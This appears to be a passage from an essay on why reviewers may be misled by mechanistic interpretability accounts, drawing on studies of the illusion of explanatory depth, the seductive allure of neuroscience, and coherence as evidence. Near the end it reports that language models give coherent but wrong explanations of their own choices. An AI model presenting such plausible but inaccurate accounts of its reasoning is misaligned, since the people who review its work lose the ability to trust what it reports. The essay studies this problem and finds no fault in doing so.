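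Expertise may not protect people either. Gaviria and Corredor cite Fisher and Keil, who found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. This is troubling for peer review, where editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the field. People are also more likely to overestimate their knowledge of a topic when told it belongs to their area of expertise.

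Lawson studied how well people understand bicycles, whose pedals, chain and frame are all visible. Most people could not draw these parts in the right places or pick out a correct drawing, and many experts failed too. Lawson tested what people knew, which avoids the problems of asking them to re-rate their own understanding, but knowing how to ride a bicycle is a different kind of expertise from a researcher's.

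*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion may affect scientific thinking too, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, discusses the view that scientists' explanations may be about as patchy as lay people's. Both draw mainly on experiments with lay people. An interpretability researcher who has taken apart dozens of circuits has far more practice at explaining them than a graduate has at explaining thermodynamics. That practice might reduce the illusion, or it might make a new circuit feel familiar before the researcher has understood it.

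### From zippers to mechanistic accounts

The argument that the illusion makes reviewers too ready to believe mechanistic accounts needs three premises:

1. People overrate their grasp of mechanisms until they try to explain them.
2. Reviewers usually judge an account without trying to reproduce the explanation.
3. Overrating one's grasp of an account makes one more likely to accept it.

The experiments support the claim that people overrate their grasp of mechanisms, even if part of the measured drop in ratings comes from rating twice. But participants rated knowledge they already had, often picked up casually over years, whereas a reviewer rates their grasp of a document they have just read and can consult again. The reviewer might remember the document better than they remember how a zipper works, or might find it so easy to follow that they never notice what they have missed.

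Some studies are closer to what reviewers do. Zemla and Corral cite one by Rhodes and colleagues in which people read a flawed scientific report. Those who did worse on a test of overriding tempting wrong answers said they understood the mechanism better. Fernbach and colleagues found that people who enjoy hard thinking felt they understood more as explanations became more detailed, while others did not. Many reviewers presumably enjoy hard thinking. Chromik and colleagues have since looked for the illusion among people reading explanations of an AI system. It seems reasonable to expect some form of it among reviewers, though not necessarily to the same degree.

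Experiments on zippers cannot show whether reviewers usually skip the step of explaining. Shiffrin and colleagues believe that reviewers often trust a complicated procedure without working through it, but they base this on an impression rather than a count. Some reviewers of mechanistic accounts, however, rerun the code or try to derive from the results what an attention head must be doing.

Summarizing a paper may not count as explaining it. Conference review forms commonly ask for a summary, and a reviewer could write a good one that lists the attention heads and the main results without saying how any head affects another. That may be closer to listing reasons for a policy, which left people's ratings of their own understanding unchanged, than to explaining how the policy would work. But Johnson and colleagues found that thinking hard about whether you could explain something also lowers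 these ratings, though less than writing out the explanation does. So a conscientious reviewer might correct part of the illusion without writing anything down. Testing this would require records of what reviewers do before they reach a judgement.

The weakest of the three premises is that overestimating their own understanding leads people to accept an explanation. In the standard experiments, researchers ask people how well they understand something, but never whether they believe a particular explanation of it. A reviewer's confidence that they understand an explanation can also lead them to reject it, because they think they can see where it goes wrong.

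The illusion might also make people less willing to accept expert advice. Wilson cites research suggesting that people who think they understand a subject may turn such advice down. A experiment published by Meyers and colleagues in 2020 also fits this possibility. They asked people to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then told them what either professional economists or members of the public thought. After failing to explain the issue, people moved their opinions further towards the economists than towards the public. The same happened when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

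A reviewer who tries to explain a circuit and fails might decide that the authors have not shown enough, and trust the account less. But the reviewer might instead assume that the authors understand the circuit far better, and trust the account more. This second reaction would correct the reviewer's illusion about their own understanding, but leave them with an unjustified belief about how much the authors understand.

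To test the premise, researchers would need to ask randomly chosen reviewers to explain an account before judging it, then compare their judgements with those of reviewers who had only read it. Both groups would need to judge false accounts as well as true ones, because explaining might simply lower confidence in true and false accounts alike. Explaining would help reviewers tell them apart only if it exposed problems specific to the false accounts, and a coherent false account might have no such problems.

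## The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations

The seductive allure effect is people's tendency to rate an explanation higher when it includes irrelevant neuroscience information. Experiments on this effect resemble reviewing more than the zipper experiments do, because participants judge explanations that someone else wrote, and the researchers know in advance which ones are good.

### Good and circular explanations

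Frank Keil, who had described the illusion of explanatory depth with Rozenblit, also worked on the first of these experiments. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who see a list of facts that about half the population knows overestimate how many others know the ones they know themselves. The explanation came in four versions, paraphrased here.

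| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People struggle to take the viewpoint of someone who knows less, so they project their own knowledge onto others | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves |
| With neuroscience | The same, plus a claim that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge | The same, plus the same claim about the frontal lobe |

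The circular version only repeats the finding. The claim about the frontal lobe identifies a brain region but doesn't explain why people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it.

Novices (81), students taking a cognitive neuroscience class (22) and neuroscience experts (48) rated how satisfying each explanation was on a scale from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones, with average ratings of 0.88 and −0.28 (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*). Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

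The students were drawn to the neuroscience more strongly than the novices were, which might mean that a little training makes people more vulnerable. But there were only 22 students, and each rated explanations with and without neuroscience, whereas each novice saw only one kind. Later research found larger effects when people see both kinds, so this difference in design could explain some of the gap.

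### Was it only the length?

The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed a subtler problem with the wording. Without neuroscience, the circular explanation was that the curse happens *because* people make more mistakes about others' knowledge, which makes the circularity easy to spot. With neuroscience, "because" introduced the frontal lobe instead, and a separate sentence repeated the finding. Readers might therefore have missed the circularity even if the neuroscience didn't impress them.

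To fix this, the team put the irrelevant sentence at the end, after an unchanged explanation. They also wrote comparison sentences from other fields. For the curse of knowledge, the social science sentence linked self-knowledge to growing up in an interdependent society, and the "hard science" sentence linked it to changes in the structure of DNA. In total, 385 students took part in four experiments. The table shows how many points neuroscience added on average, on a seven-point scale, compared with each alternative, and how many a good explanation added compared with a circular one.

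| Experiment | Neuroscience instead of no added sentence | Neuroscience instead of social science | Neuroscience instead of hard science | Good explanation instead of circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | Not tested | 0.80 |
| 3 | Not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Length cannot explain all of this, because explanations with neuroscience sentences got higher ratings than those with social science sentences of similar length. Better writing does not explain it either, because another 39 students who saw the added sentences on their own rated the hard science ones slightly higher than the neuroscience ones.

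Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, worried that sentences from unrelated fields might have put readers off, making neuroscience look good by comparison. They wrote long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience, and filled out the long versions that had no neuroscience with extra psychology. Long explanations received an average rating of 0.34, and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34, and those without it 0.11. Length and neuroscience independently raised ratings.

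The effect did not depend on technical vocabulary. Weisberg and colleagues got similar ratings whether an explanation just mentioned "brain scans" or mentioned "fMRI scans" and named brain areas. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that students who reasoned better were about as susceptible to the neuroscience as everyone else, even though in three of their four experiments, students who did better on at least some of the reasoning tests were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones.

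### When only the bad explanation mentions the brain

In a 2008 study, adding neuroscience mainly raised the ratings of circular explanations. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that it raised the ratings of good and circular explanations about equally. This seems less worrying at first, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

But adding a neuroscience sentence preserves the ranking only if every explanation gets one. In the first experiment, good explanations were rated 0.70 points higher than circular ones on average, and adding a neuroscience sentence raised ratings by an average of 0.88 points. The difference suggests that a circular explanation with neuroscience would have been rated about 0.2 points higher than a good one without it.

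In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues tested what happens when only the worse of two explanations mentions neuroscience. They showed people a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equal. People chose the good one on 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. Most of the effect came from undergraduates. Workers recruited online did not choose the good explanation significantly less often when only the circular one mentioned neuroscience than when neither did.

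Participants also gave reasons for their choices, and in 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain, they counted it in the explanation's favour. One undergraduate objected that naming the frontal lobe tells you only where the processing happens. The same objection would be fair for some descriptions of attention heads.

Whether irrelevant detail makes reviewers worse at ranking explanations therefore depends partly on which explanations contain it. If weak explanations contain more of it than strong ones, it can mislead reviewers even when adding it raises the ratings of both kinds by the same amount.

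### Brain images

A separate claim, also from 2008, was that pictures of the brain are persuasive. McCabe and Castel gave students summaries of brain research with a brain scan, a bar chart or no picture, and the students rated the scientific reasoning highest when they saw the scan. Critics pointed out that the scans and bar charts did not contain the same information. In one made-up study, the conclusion depended on two activities using similar parts of the temporal lobe. The scans showed where the activity was, while the bar chart showed only how much there was, so readers may have been right to find the scans more convincing.

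The effect of brain images has mostly failed to replicate. Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with almost 2,000 participants and found that a brain image made little difference, as Fernandez-Duque and colleagues report. Hook and Farah reached the same conclusion using short descriptions of fictional research. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added a brain scan to explanations that already contained irrelevant neuroscience, ratings rose by only 0.05 points.

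A 2013 commentary from the radio station KNKX cites experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues as a sign that images can still influence people, perhaps when the images stand out and readers have little else to go on. But the evidence gives no strong reason to think that a striking circuit diagram would persuade a reviewer by its looks alone. A diagram also conveys information, so a reviewer who finds an explanation more convincing with one may have a good reason, as the students looking at scans may have had.

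### How large is the effect?

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. It included studies of text, images and mock jurors. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.25 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On a seven-point scale, this effect would be 0.45 points if the standard deviation were 1.8 points.

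The effect varies a lot from study to study. Bennett and McLaughlin's prediction interval, which estimates the probable range of the effect in a new study of this kind, runs from −0.22 to 0.72, so a new experiment could plausibly find that neuroscience lowers ratings. They also found signs of publication bias. Studies with positive results may have been more likely to be published, in which case the true average could be smaller.

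Neuroscience text had a larger effect than images. The effect was also larger when the same people judged material both with and without neuroscience. It was stronger when researchers asked people how satisfied they were, or how well they thought they understood, than when they asked for a jury verdict or a rating of how convincing something was. Bennett and McLaughlin had not planned this comparison between types of question, so it needs confirming.

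If this finding holds up, it weakens the link between the seductive allure effect and what reviewers accept. An irrelevant sentence might make a reviewer feel that they understand an account better without making them much more likely to believe it. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) add in a blog post, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, that the effects involve no objective change in understanding. So a reader could have an illusion of understanding without accepting the explanation.

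Prior beliefs may also influence how people respond to neuroscience. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a fictional brain-scanning study whose results suggested either that the death penalty deters crime or that it does not. People rated the neuroscience highly when it agreed with their own view and poorly when it did not. A second experiment, on abortion, had the same result. Weisberg and colleagues point out that nobody in these experiments read a version without neuroscience, so the results do not show whether neuroscience was more persuasive than other evidence would have been. But the results suggest that a reviewer who already suspects that a model is deceptive might be too easily satisfied by an explanation that cites a "deception feature".

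### Does expertise help?

Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues ran the curse-of-knowledge item as a classroom exercise for biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen. Each of the 887 students rated one of the four versions, this time on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
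| With neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The students, like the experts in 2008, liked the good explanation best without the neuroscience. Adding the neuroscience sentence barely raised their rating of the circular explanation but lowered their rating of the good one by more than half a point. The gap between the ratings therefore shrank by about three quarters, even though there was little sign of a seductive allure. A reviewer who dislikes padding could make a similar mistake by marking down a correct account for its irrelevant details.

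These figures come from a single item, and Väth and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. The results varied widely from year to year, and the overall pattern became clear only after about 400 students took part. The item may also be unusual, since it produced a similar pattern when the team reused it online.

Their online study used all 18 items. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors in neuroscience and related fields, and most rated four explanations. The average rating was 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for circular ones, on the original scale from −3 to +3. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and experts rated circular explanations lower when neuroscience was added.

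Yet the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations did not grow significantly with expertise. Some people with years of academic experience gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only restated the finding. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found almost the reverse for reasoning ability. People who reasoned better were better at recognizing circular explanations but no less swayed by neuroscience. Resisting an irrelevant detail and noticing that an explanation is circular may be separate skills.

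Expertise may still help people recognise an empty explanation. Only 84 of the 430 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the team could have missed a modest difference. Ratings also varied about as much from item to item as they did between good and circular explanations. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy for *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019). According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in that study gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a gap of about 2.2 points.

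Interpretability researchers might therefore quickly dismiss an irrelevant sentence about attention heads. The evidence is less clear on whether they would also notice that the rest of the explanation was circular. Policy officials and safety staff from other fields may also have to judge mechanistic explanations, and they are more like the less expert participants.

### Lizards, hormones and the next level down

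People might prefer any explanation that mentions smaller parts or more basic processes, even when the mention adds nothing. Philosophers call such explanations reductive. A general preference for them would be the best reason to expect a similar effect with AI models, because features and attention heads are parts of a model much as brain regions are parts of a brain. If the effect is instead limited to neuroscience, it has little to do with AI.

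In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this idea with 259 people. They ordered six sciences from top to bottom: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Each explanation either stayed within its own science or included irrelevant information from the science below. Physics has no science below it, so the added information there referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

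One biology item was about why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the lizards are defending their territory against rivals. The bad one was that they are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions of both added that aggressive behaviour is associated with testosterone and other hormones. The team kept the four versions within four words of each other in length, and experts confirmed that the added information explained nothing further.

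Reductive explanations received an average rating of 1.26, and the others 1.04. When each science was tested separately, the difference was statistically significant only for psychology. Reductive explanations were also rated higher in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but by a smaller margin, and in social science they were rated lower. Quality had a much larger effect, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53.

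Among the workers recruited online, reductive information raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and of good ones from 1.71 to 1.80, so the gap narrowed from 1.19 to 0.81. The gap did not narrow significantly among the undergraduates.

A preference for the next level down could also explain why neuroscience had a larger effect than genetics and physics in the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, because neuroscience is directly below psychology on the ladder and the others are further away. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, found some support for this when they asked 82 people which methods would help answer various scientific questions. People usually chose methods from the same science or the one just below it, and they were especially likely to choose neuroscience for questions about psychology.

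Fernandez-Duque and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people see the brain as the engine of the mind and so find it uniquely relevant to psychology. Prestige alone did not seem to explain the effect. The students they tested admired the natural sciences more than the social sciences, but rated explanations with hard science sentences only slightly above those with social science sentences in one experiment, and no higher in the next. If the effect depends on belief in the brain's special role, it might carry over to AI only among people who think of a neural network as a kind of brain, which terms such as "neuron" and "attention" may encourage.

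The general preference for reductive explanations is also in doubt. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that failed to replicate it. There is much more evidence for the effect of neuroscience on explanations in psychology than for extending that effect to other sciences, as an argument about AI must do.

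### A fruit feature and a miscounted letter

Applying these experiments to mechanistic accounts raises a more basic difficulty. The frontal lobe sentence was irrelevant because the question was about psychology, and the good explanation answered it without mentioning the brain. But the question of how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary" is about the model's internals, so removing the S-inhibition heads from the answer would remove a step of the mechanism. A reviewer who rates an account higher because it describes the model's parts may be recognising that it addresses the question.

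Critics have similarly objected that the added information in the psychology experiments might have actually improved the explanations. In their 2018 study, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to choose among research methods instead of rating explanations, partly to avoid this problem. Readers may also reasonably assume that nobody would mention the frontal lobe unless it mattered.

A true parallel needs a question that can be answered well without mentioning features. Suppose a language model writes that "strawberry" contains two *r*s, and someone asks why. The good explanation below depends on the model reading the word as a few fragments, so researchers would have to choose a model for which the explanation is correct.

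| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without internals | The model receives the word as a few fragments, not as separate letters, so it has to rely on what it has learned about spelling | The model makes more mistakes when it has to count the letters in a word than when it only has to use the word |
| With internals | The same, plus: "A sparse autoencoder shows that a feature representing fruit is active when the model reads this word" | The same, plus the same sentence about the fruit feature |

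The sentence about the feature could well be true, but it doesn't explain the miscount, because the model could recognise a strawberry as a fruit and still count its letters correctly.

A fair test would also need an equally long, irrelevant sentence that does not mention the model's internals, such as one reporting that the model can suggest several recipes for strawberries. If the sentence about the fruit feature raised ratings and the one about recipes did not, length could not be the reason. Another version could mention the computer chips that run the model, which are at an even lower level than features. If people prefer explanations that refer to the next level down, mentioning the feature should raise ratings more than mentioning the chips.

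AI researchers could test whether the added sentence is irrelevant more directly than psychologists can. Weisberg and colleagues had to rely on experts' judgement that mentioning the frontal lobe explained nothing. AI researchers could switch off the fruit feature and see whether the model still miscounts. If it did, the feature would not be necessary for the mistake, although the backup heads in GPT-2 Small show that a part can matter even when the model produces the same output without it.

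Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind. The psychology results suggest that the fruit feature would impress newcomers more than specialists, and that it would increase readers' sense of understanding more than their belief in the explanation. Given the failed replications, it is quite possible that the sentence would have no effect.

Even a clear result would apply only to some of the mistakes that reviewers can make. An attentive reader can spot a circular explanation from the text, without knowing anything about the model. The false account in which GPT-2 Small's name movers copy both names is not circular, and every part it mentions has a role in the proposed mechanism. It is wrong because the heads do something else, so even a reader immune to the seductive allure effect could believe it.

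In real mechanistic accounts, a closer match to the irrelevant neuroscience is a true measurement that has no bearing on the claim beside it. An author might write that the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and add that a probe can predict from the model's activations which name occurred twice. A reader could easily take the probe result as evidence for the copying, but the evidence is just as strong without it.

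## Whether coherence and detail are evidence of truth

Even a reviewer who disregards irrelevant sentences will meet explanations in which everything is relevant and all the parts fit together. Such explanations often make readers feel they have understood. Philosophers disagree about how strongly that feeling indicates that an explanation is correct. Much depends on how often correct explanations produce it compared with incorrect ones.

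### Trout's argument

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that a sense of understanding is no sign that an explanation is correct. He means the satisfying feeling that someone has properly answered a question. His argument has five premises:

1. People accept an explanation, and stop looking for a better one, when it feels right.
2. This feeling is a kind of confidence, and people are overconfident.
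3. Knowing how something turned out makes it seem more predictable than it was, which strengthens the feeling.
4. Many false theories have felt right to the people who held them.
5. People can know things without having the feeling at all.

To show that people are overconfident, Trout relies on a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most common causes of death in the United States and what odds they would give that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99% certainty, were right 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

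These figures show very poor calibration, but people were still right more often when they were surer. So the experiment is better evidence that confidence is inflated than that it is uninformative. Trout replies in effect that confidence in explanations is no more reliable than confidence in answers about causes of death. It may well be less reliable, since Rozenblit and Keil found a much weaker illusion for facts than for mechanisms. Trout also mentions that people can learn to be better calibrated if someone keeps telling them how accurate they were. Scientists rarely get such feedback, and a reviewer may never find out whether an account they accepted was correct.

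Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower ones to outcomes they believed had not. Three to six months later, 84% of them showed this hindsight bias.

Someone who reads an explanation usually knows the result already, which can make the result seem obvious. Trout suggests demonstrating this by telling a colleague that psychologists have found that each bystander is more likely to help a person in trouble when more bystanders are present. The colleague will explain why this is obvious, and you can then reveal that the experiment found the opposite. Similarly, a reviewer might be just as unsurprised to read that GPT-2 Small's name movers copy both names as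 to read that they copy "Mary".

Trout's historical examples include Galen, who blamed melancholy on black bile, and Ptolemy, who thought it pointless to look for other reasons why objects fall once it was clear that the earth was at the centre. Copernicus wrote that the mind "shudders" at the alternatives to his own theory. He was right that the earth orbits the sun, but Trout thinks the shudder had nothing to do with his being right. These cases show that a false theory can feel right, but not how informative the feeling is, because nobody recorded the false theories that felt wrong and that their inventors dropped.

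Trout gives an example of people gaining knowledge without a feeling of understanding. Listeners spent several days hearing words spoken by different people. They later recognised words faster and with fewer mistakes when one of those people said them, although they had never noticed that they were learning the voices. Calling this "understanding" is a stretch, but it is a reminder that a reviewer can also be wrong to reject a correct account because it didn't give them a feeling of understanding.

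Trout accepts that a good explanation is coherent, meaning complete, plausible and consistent. But people judge plausibility by the theories they already hold, so someone with a badly mistaken theory will find mistaken explanations plausible. He concludes that the feeling of understanding is a sign of truth only when a person already has a good theory, and even then he doubts that the feeling helps them find the truth.

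### Philosophers who find a use for the feeling

De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, accused Trout of treating understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that this was a fundamental misinterpretation. He said he had criticized the feeling of understanding, not understanding itself, and had always contrasted "counterfeit" understanding with the genuine kind.

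Trout and de Regt are closer than their exchange suggests. De Regt also thinks that the feeling of understanding has no role in establishing knowledge (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009, *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*). He defends intelligibility, the value that scientists place on whatever makes a theory easy for them to use in building models. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) says that people understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to predict how it will behave. In his view, the theory must be intelligible for this but need not be true. He counts this as an advantage because scientists learn a lot from simplified and even fictional models. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that Trout, too, identifies understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

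Both philosophers would therefore tell a reviewer to judge an account by what they can do with it rather than by how clear it feels. This is good advice, but an intelligible account can make accurate predictions and still be false, like the one in which the name movers copy both names.

Stephen Grimm and Peter Lipton defend the feeling of understanding itself, as de Regt and colleagues report. Grimm calls it conditionally reliable. People tend to feel that they understand something when it fits their other beliefs, so the feeling is about as trustworthy as those beliefs, and people can check it by reviewing them. Trout says almost the same about having a good theory, but takes it as a reason to ignore the feeling, while Grimm takes it as a reason to use the feeling with care.

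On Grimm's view, a reviewer's feeling of understanding should be more reliable in some fields than in others. A chemist who finds a proposed reaction plausible is relying on long-tested theory. Someone who finds a circuit plausible may be relying on the beliefs that each attention head has one function and that features match human concepts, both of which researchers still dispute.

Lipton sees the feeling of understanding as a reward that keeps scientists searching and as a guide to which explanation they should prefer. He distinguishes it from understanding itself, which he considers a form of knowledge. His proposal seems most useful early in research, when a scientist has to decide which of several ideas to test. A reviewer usually comes in later, to decide whether the tests were good enough.

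In *Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Petri Ylikoski extends Rozenblit and Keil's findings to scientists. He thinks the feeling of understanding does real harm and that peer review developed partly to protect science from it. Peer review can expose an author's conviction to criticism, but it offers less protection if the account gives reviewers the same conviction.

### What makes explanations satisfying

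Several features make explanations more satisfying whether or not they are correct. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge the quality of explanations from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and other websites. People preferred explanations that gave more causes. The researchers suggest that enough causes make an outcome seem inevitable.

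A name can also make an explanation more satisfying, even if it adds nothing else. In *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found that people were more satisfied with an explanation of someone's behaviour when it named the tendency or condition behind it. The name led them to infer an underlying cause. Labels such as "S-inhibition head" may have the same effect.

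Explanations that are easy to process feel better too. Psychologists call this ease "fluency". Downes (2017) quotes Trout's view that "easier is better liked, and as a result, the sense of understanding is stronger", and adds that fluency can sustain completely mistaken views of the world. Trout had used the same idea earlier, in 2008, to explain why irrelevant neuroscience appeals to people. According to Bownds (2008), in *Explanatory Neurophilia*, he suggested that such details might create a misleading sense of fluency, and with it an unreliable sense of understanding.

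Researchers may have similar biases. In *The Flatland Fallacy*, Jolly and Chang (2018) suggest that psychologists often explain the mind with just two factors or two processes because people find it hard to reason about more than a few dimensions at once. They think psychologists therefore risk preferring theories they can grasp to theories that predict well. This is an opinion paper without new experiments. Its argument is also in slight tension with the preference for more causes, although someone could like a long list of causes and still want each of them to be simple.

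Satisfaction may still be some evidence that an explanation is correct. Some phenomena do have many causes, and a correct explanation might be easier to follow because its author never had to write around a contradiction. To find out, researchers need to compare how satisfied people are with correct and incorrect explanations of the same thing.

### Two videos about force

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made that comparison in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. They had noticed that popular videos sometimes teach well-known mistakes. A video on one German channel introduced force by saying that a car has a lot of it, as if an object could store force. The video had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

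They made two videos of just over two minutes, with the same visuals, the same speaker and similarly simple language. In the correct one, the speaker explained that a force accelerates an object, and that an object with no force on it can keep moving at a constant speed. In the other, the speaker claimed that moving objects contain force and stop when it runs out. Both videos used the example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop, which the correct one attributed to friction and the other to the ball running out of force.

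The participants were 149 German students training to be primary school teachers, most of whom had not taken physics in their last three years of school. Each watched a randomly assigned video. Before and after watching, they took a test in which every question had two correct answers and two that followed from the misconceptions.

| | Misconception video (69 students) | Correct video (80 students) |
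|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding afterwards (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct knowledge, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 before, 0.50 after | 0.45 before, 0.63 after |
| Misconceptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.34 before, 0.65 after | 0.33 before, 0.35 after |

The students learned what their video taught, whether it was true or false, and felt they understood force about equally well either way. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconceptions to feel more convincing because they match everyday experience, but the difference in felt understanding was only about a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

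The measure of felt understanding combined students' answers about whether they understood force, whether they needed more teaching, and whether the video was clear and scientifically correct. The experiment is therefore closer to what reviewers do than most studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, but it can't separate the feeling of understanding from the belief that the video was correct. The students may also have trusted the videos because they came from a university study, and they knew too little physics to object. An interpretability researcher would know more when judging a mechanistic account.

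Both videos ended by asking students to use what they had learned to explain why a bicycle speeds up downhill, and gave them about five minutes to think. The task did not help the students who had seen the false version. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two later experiments in which a demanding task after a physics video immediately reduced students' illusion of understanding, compared with the video alone (d = 0.69). But such a task won't necessarily expose a false explanation, because someone can apply the idea of stored force to a bicycle without running into a contradiction.

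Kulgemeyer and Wittwer also designed the false video to be as clear and coherent as the true one. The result suggests that students with little knowledge can't feel the difference between a true explanation and an equally coherent false one. It doesn't show whether false explanations are usually as coherent as true ones when nobody has matched them on purpose.

### How much coherence is worth

We can expect correct accounts to be coherent more often than incorrect ones, because the parts of a real mechanism work together and an accurate description of them should not contradict itself. Someone who describes an imaginary mechanism has to make it fit measurements of the real one.

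Suppose that half of all draft accounts are correct, and that 90% of correct drafts and 30% of incorrect ones are coherent. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 correct and 100 incorrect drafts, 90 and 30 would be coherent, so a coherent draft would be correct in 90 cases out of 120:

probability that a coherent draft is correct = 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%

Coherence has raised the reviewer's belief from 50% to 75%. It is evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

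If every author can now write up to five drafts and shows the reviewer only the first coherent one, an incorrect story fails only when all five drafts are incoherent. If the drafts are independent, the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so an incorrect story gets through about 83% of the time. A correct story almost always gets through. The reviewer's belief that a story is correct should therefore rise only to about 55% (100 / (100 + 83)).

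| Drafts allowed | Correct stories that get through | Incorrect stories that get through | Belief after reading a coherent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

The text the reviewer sees could be identical in every row. A reviewer who assumed one draft when there had been five would be 20 points too confident, and reading more carefully would not help. They would need to know how many drafts the author had discarded and why.

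Real drafts are not independent. Five attempts to tell the same false story will tend to fail because of the same inconvenient measurement, so fewer false stories would survive than the table implies. The calculation also assumes that authors discard drafts only for being incoherent. If they discarded accounts that experiments contradicted, the surviving accounts would be more likely to be correct.

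Interpretability researchers can measure a model's preference in several ways, replace activity with zeros, averages or activity from another input, and test many sets of prompts. Three measures, three kinds of replacement and five sets of prompts would make 45 analyses, and a team could publish the one with the clearest result. Sometimes there is a good reason for the choice. Wang and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they used averages to avoid noise. If a paper didn't explain its choice, a reader couldn't tell whether the researchers had made it to reduce noise or to get the result they wanted.

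This can happen without dishonesty. If Trout is right that people stop looking when an explanation feels right, then a researcher will keep trying analyses until the results make sense. The researcher may not remember the earlier attempts as drafts. The account a reviewer reads may therefore be coherent mostly because of when the researcher decided to stop.

Language models weaken coherence as evidence in another way, because they can write a coherent explanation at the first attempt whether or not it is correct. If a model's explanations were coherent 95% of the time when correct and 95% of the time when incorrect, a reviewer who gave an explanation a 50% chance of being correct should still give it 50% after finding it coherent, even knowing that the model wrote only one draft.

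*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) offers some evidence that an explanation can be coherent but wrong. Chacón Sartori had language models choose settings for compilers, which turn code into machine instructions, and for training machine-learning systems, and explain their choices. In the task where the models could observe less, their choices often worked although their explanations were wrong. In the other task, they often explained the problem correctly but still failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks. He borrows Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true, and argues that training rewards language models for producing lovely ones. He covers only two tasks, neither of them in interpretability, and acknowledges that the result may not generalise.

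### Agreement between separate tests

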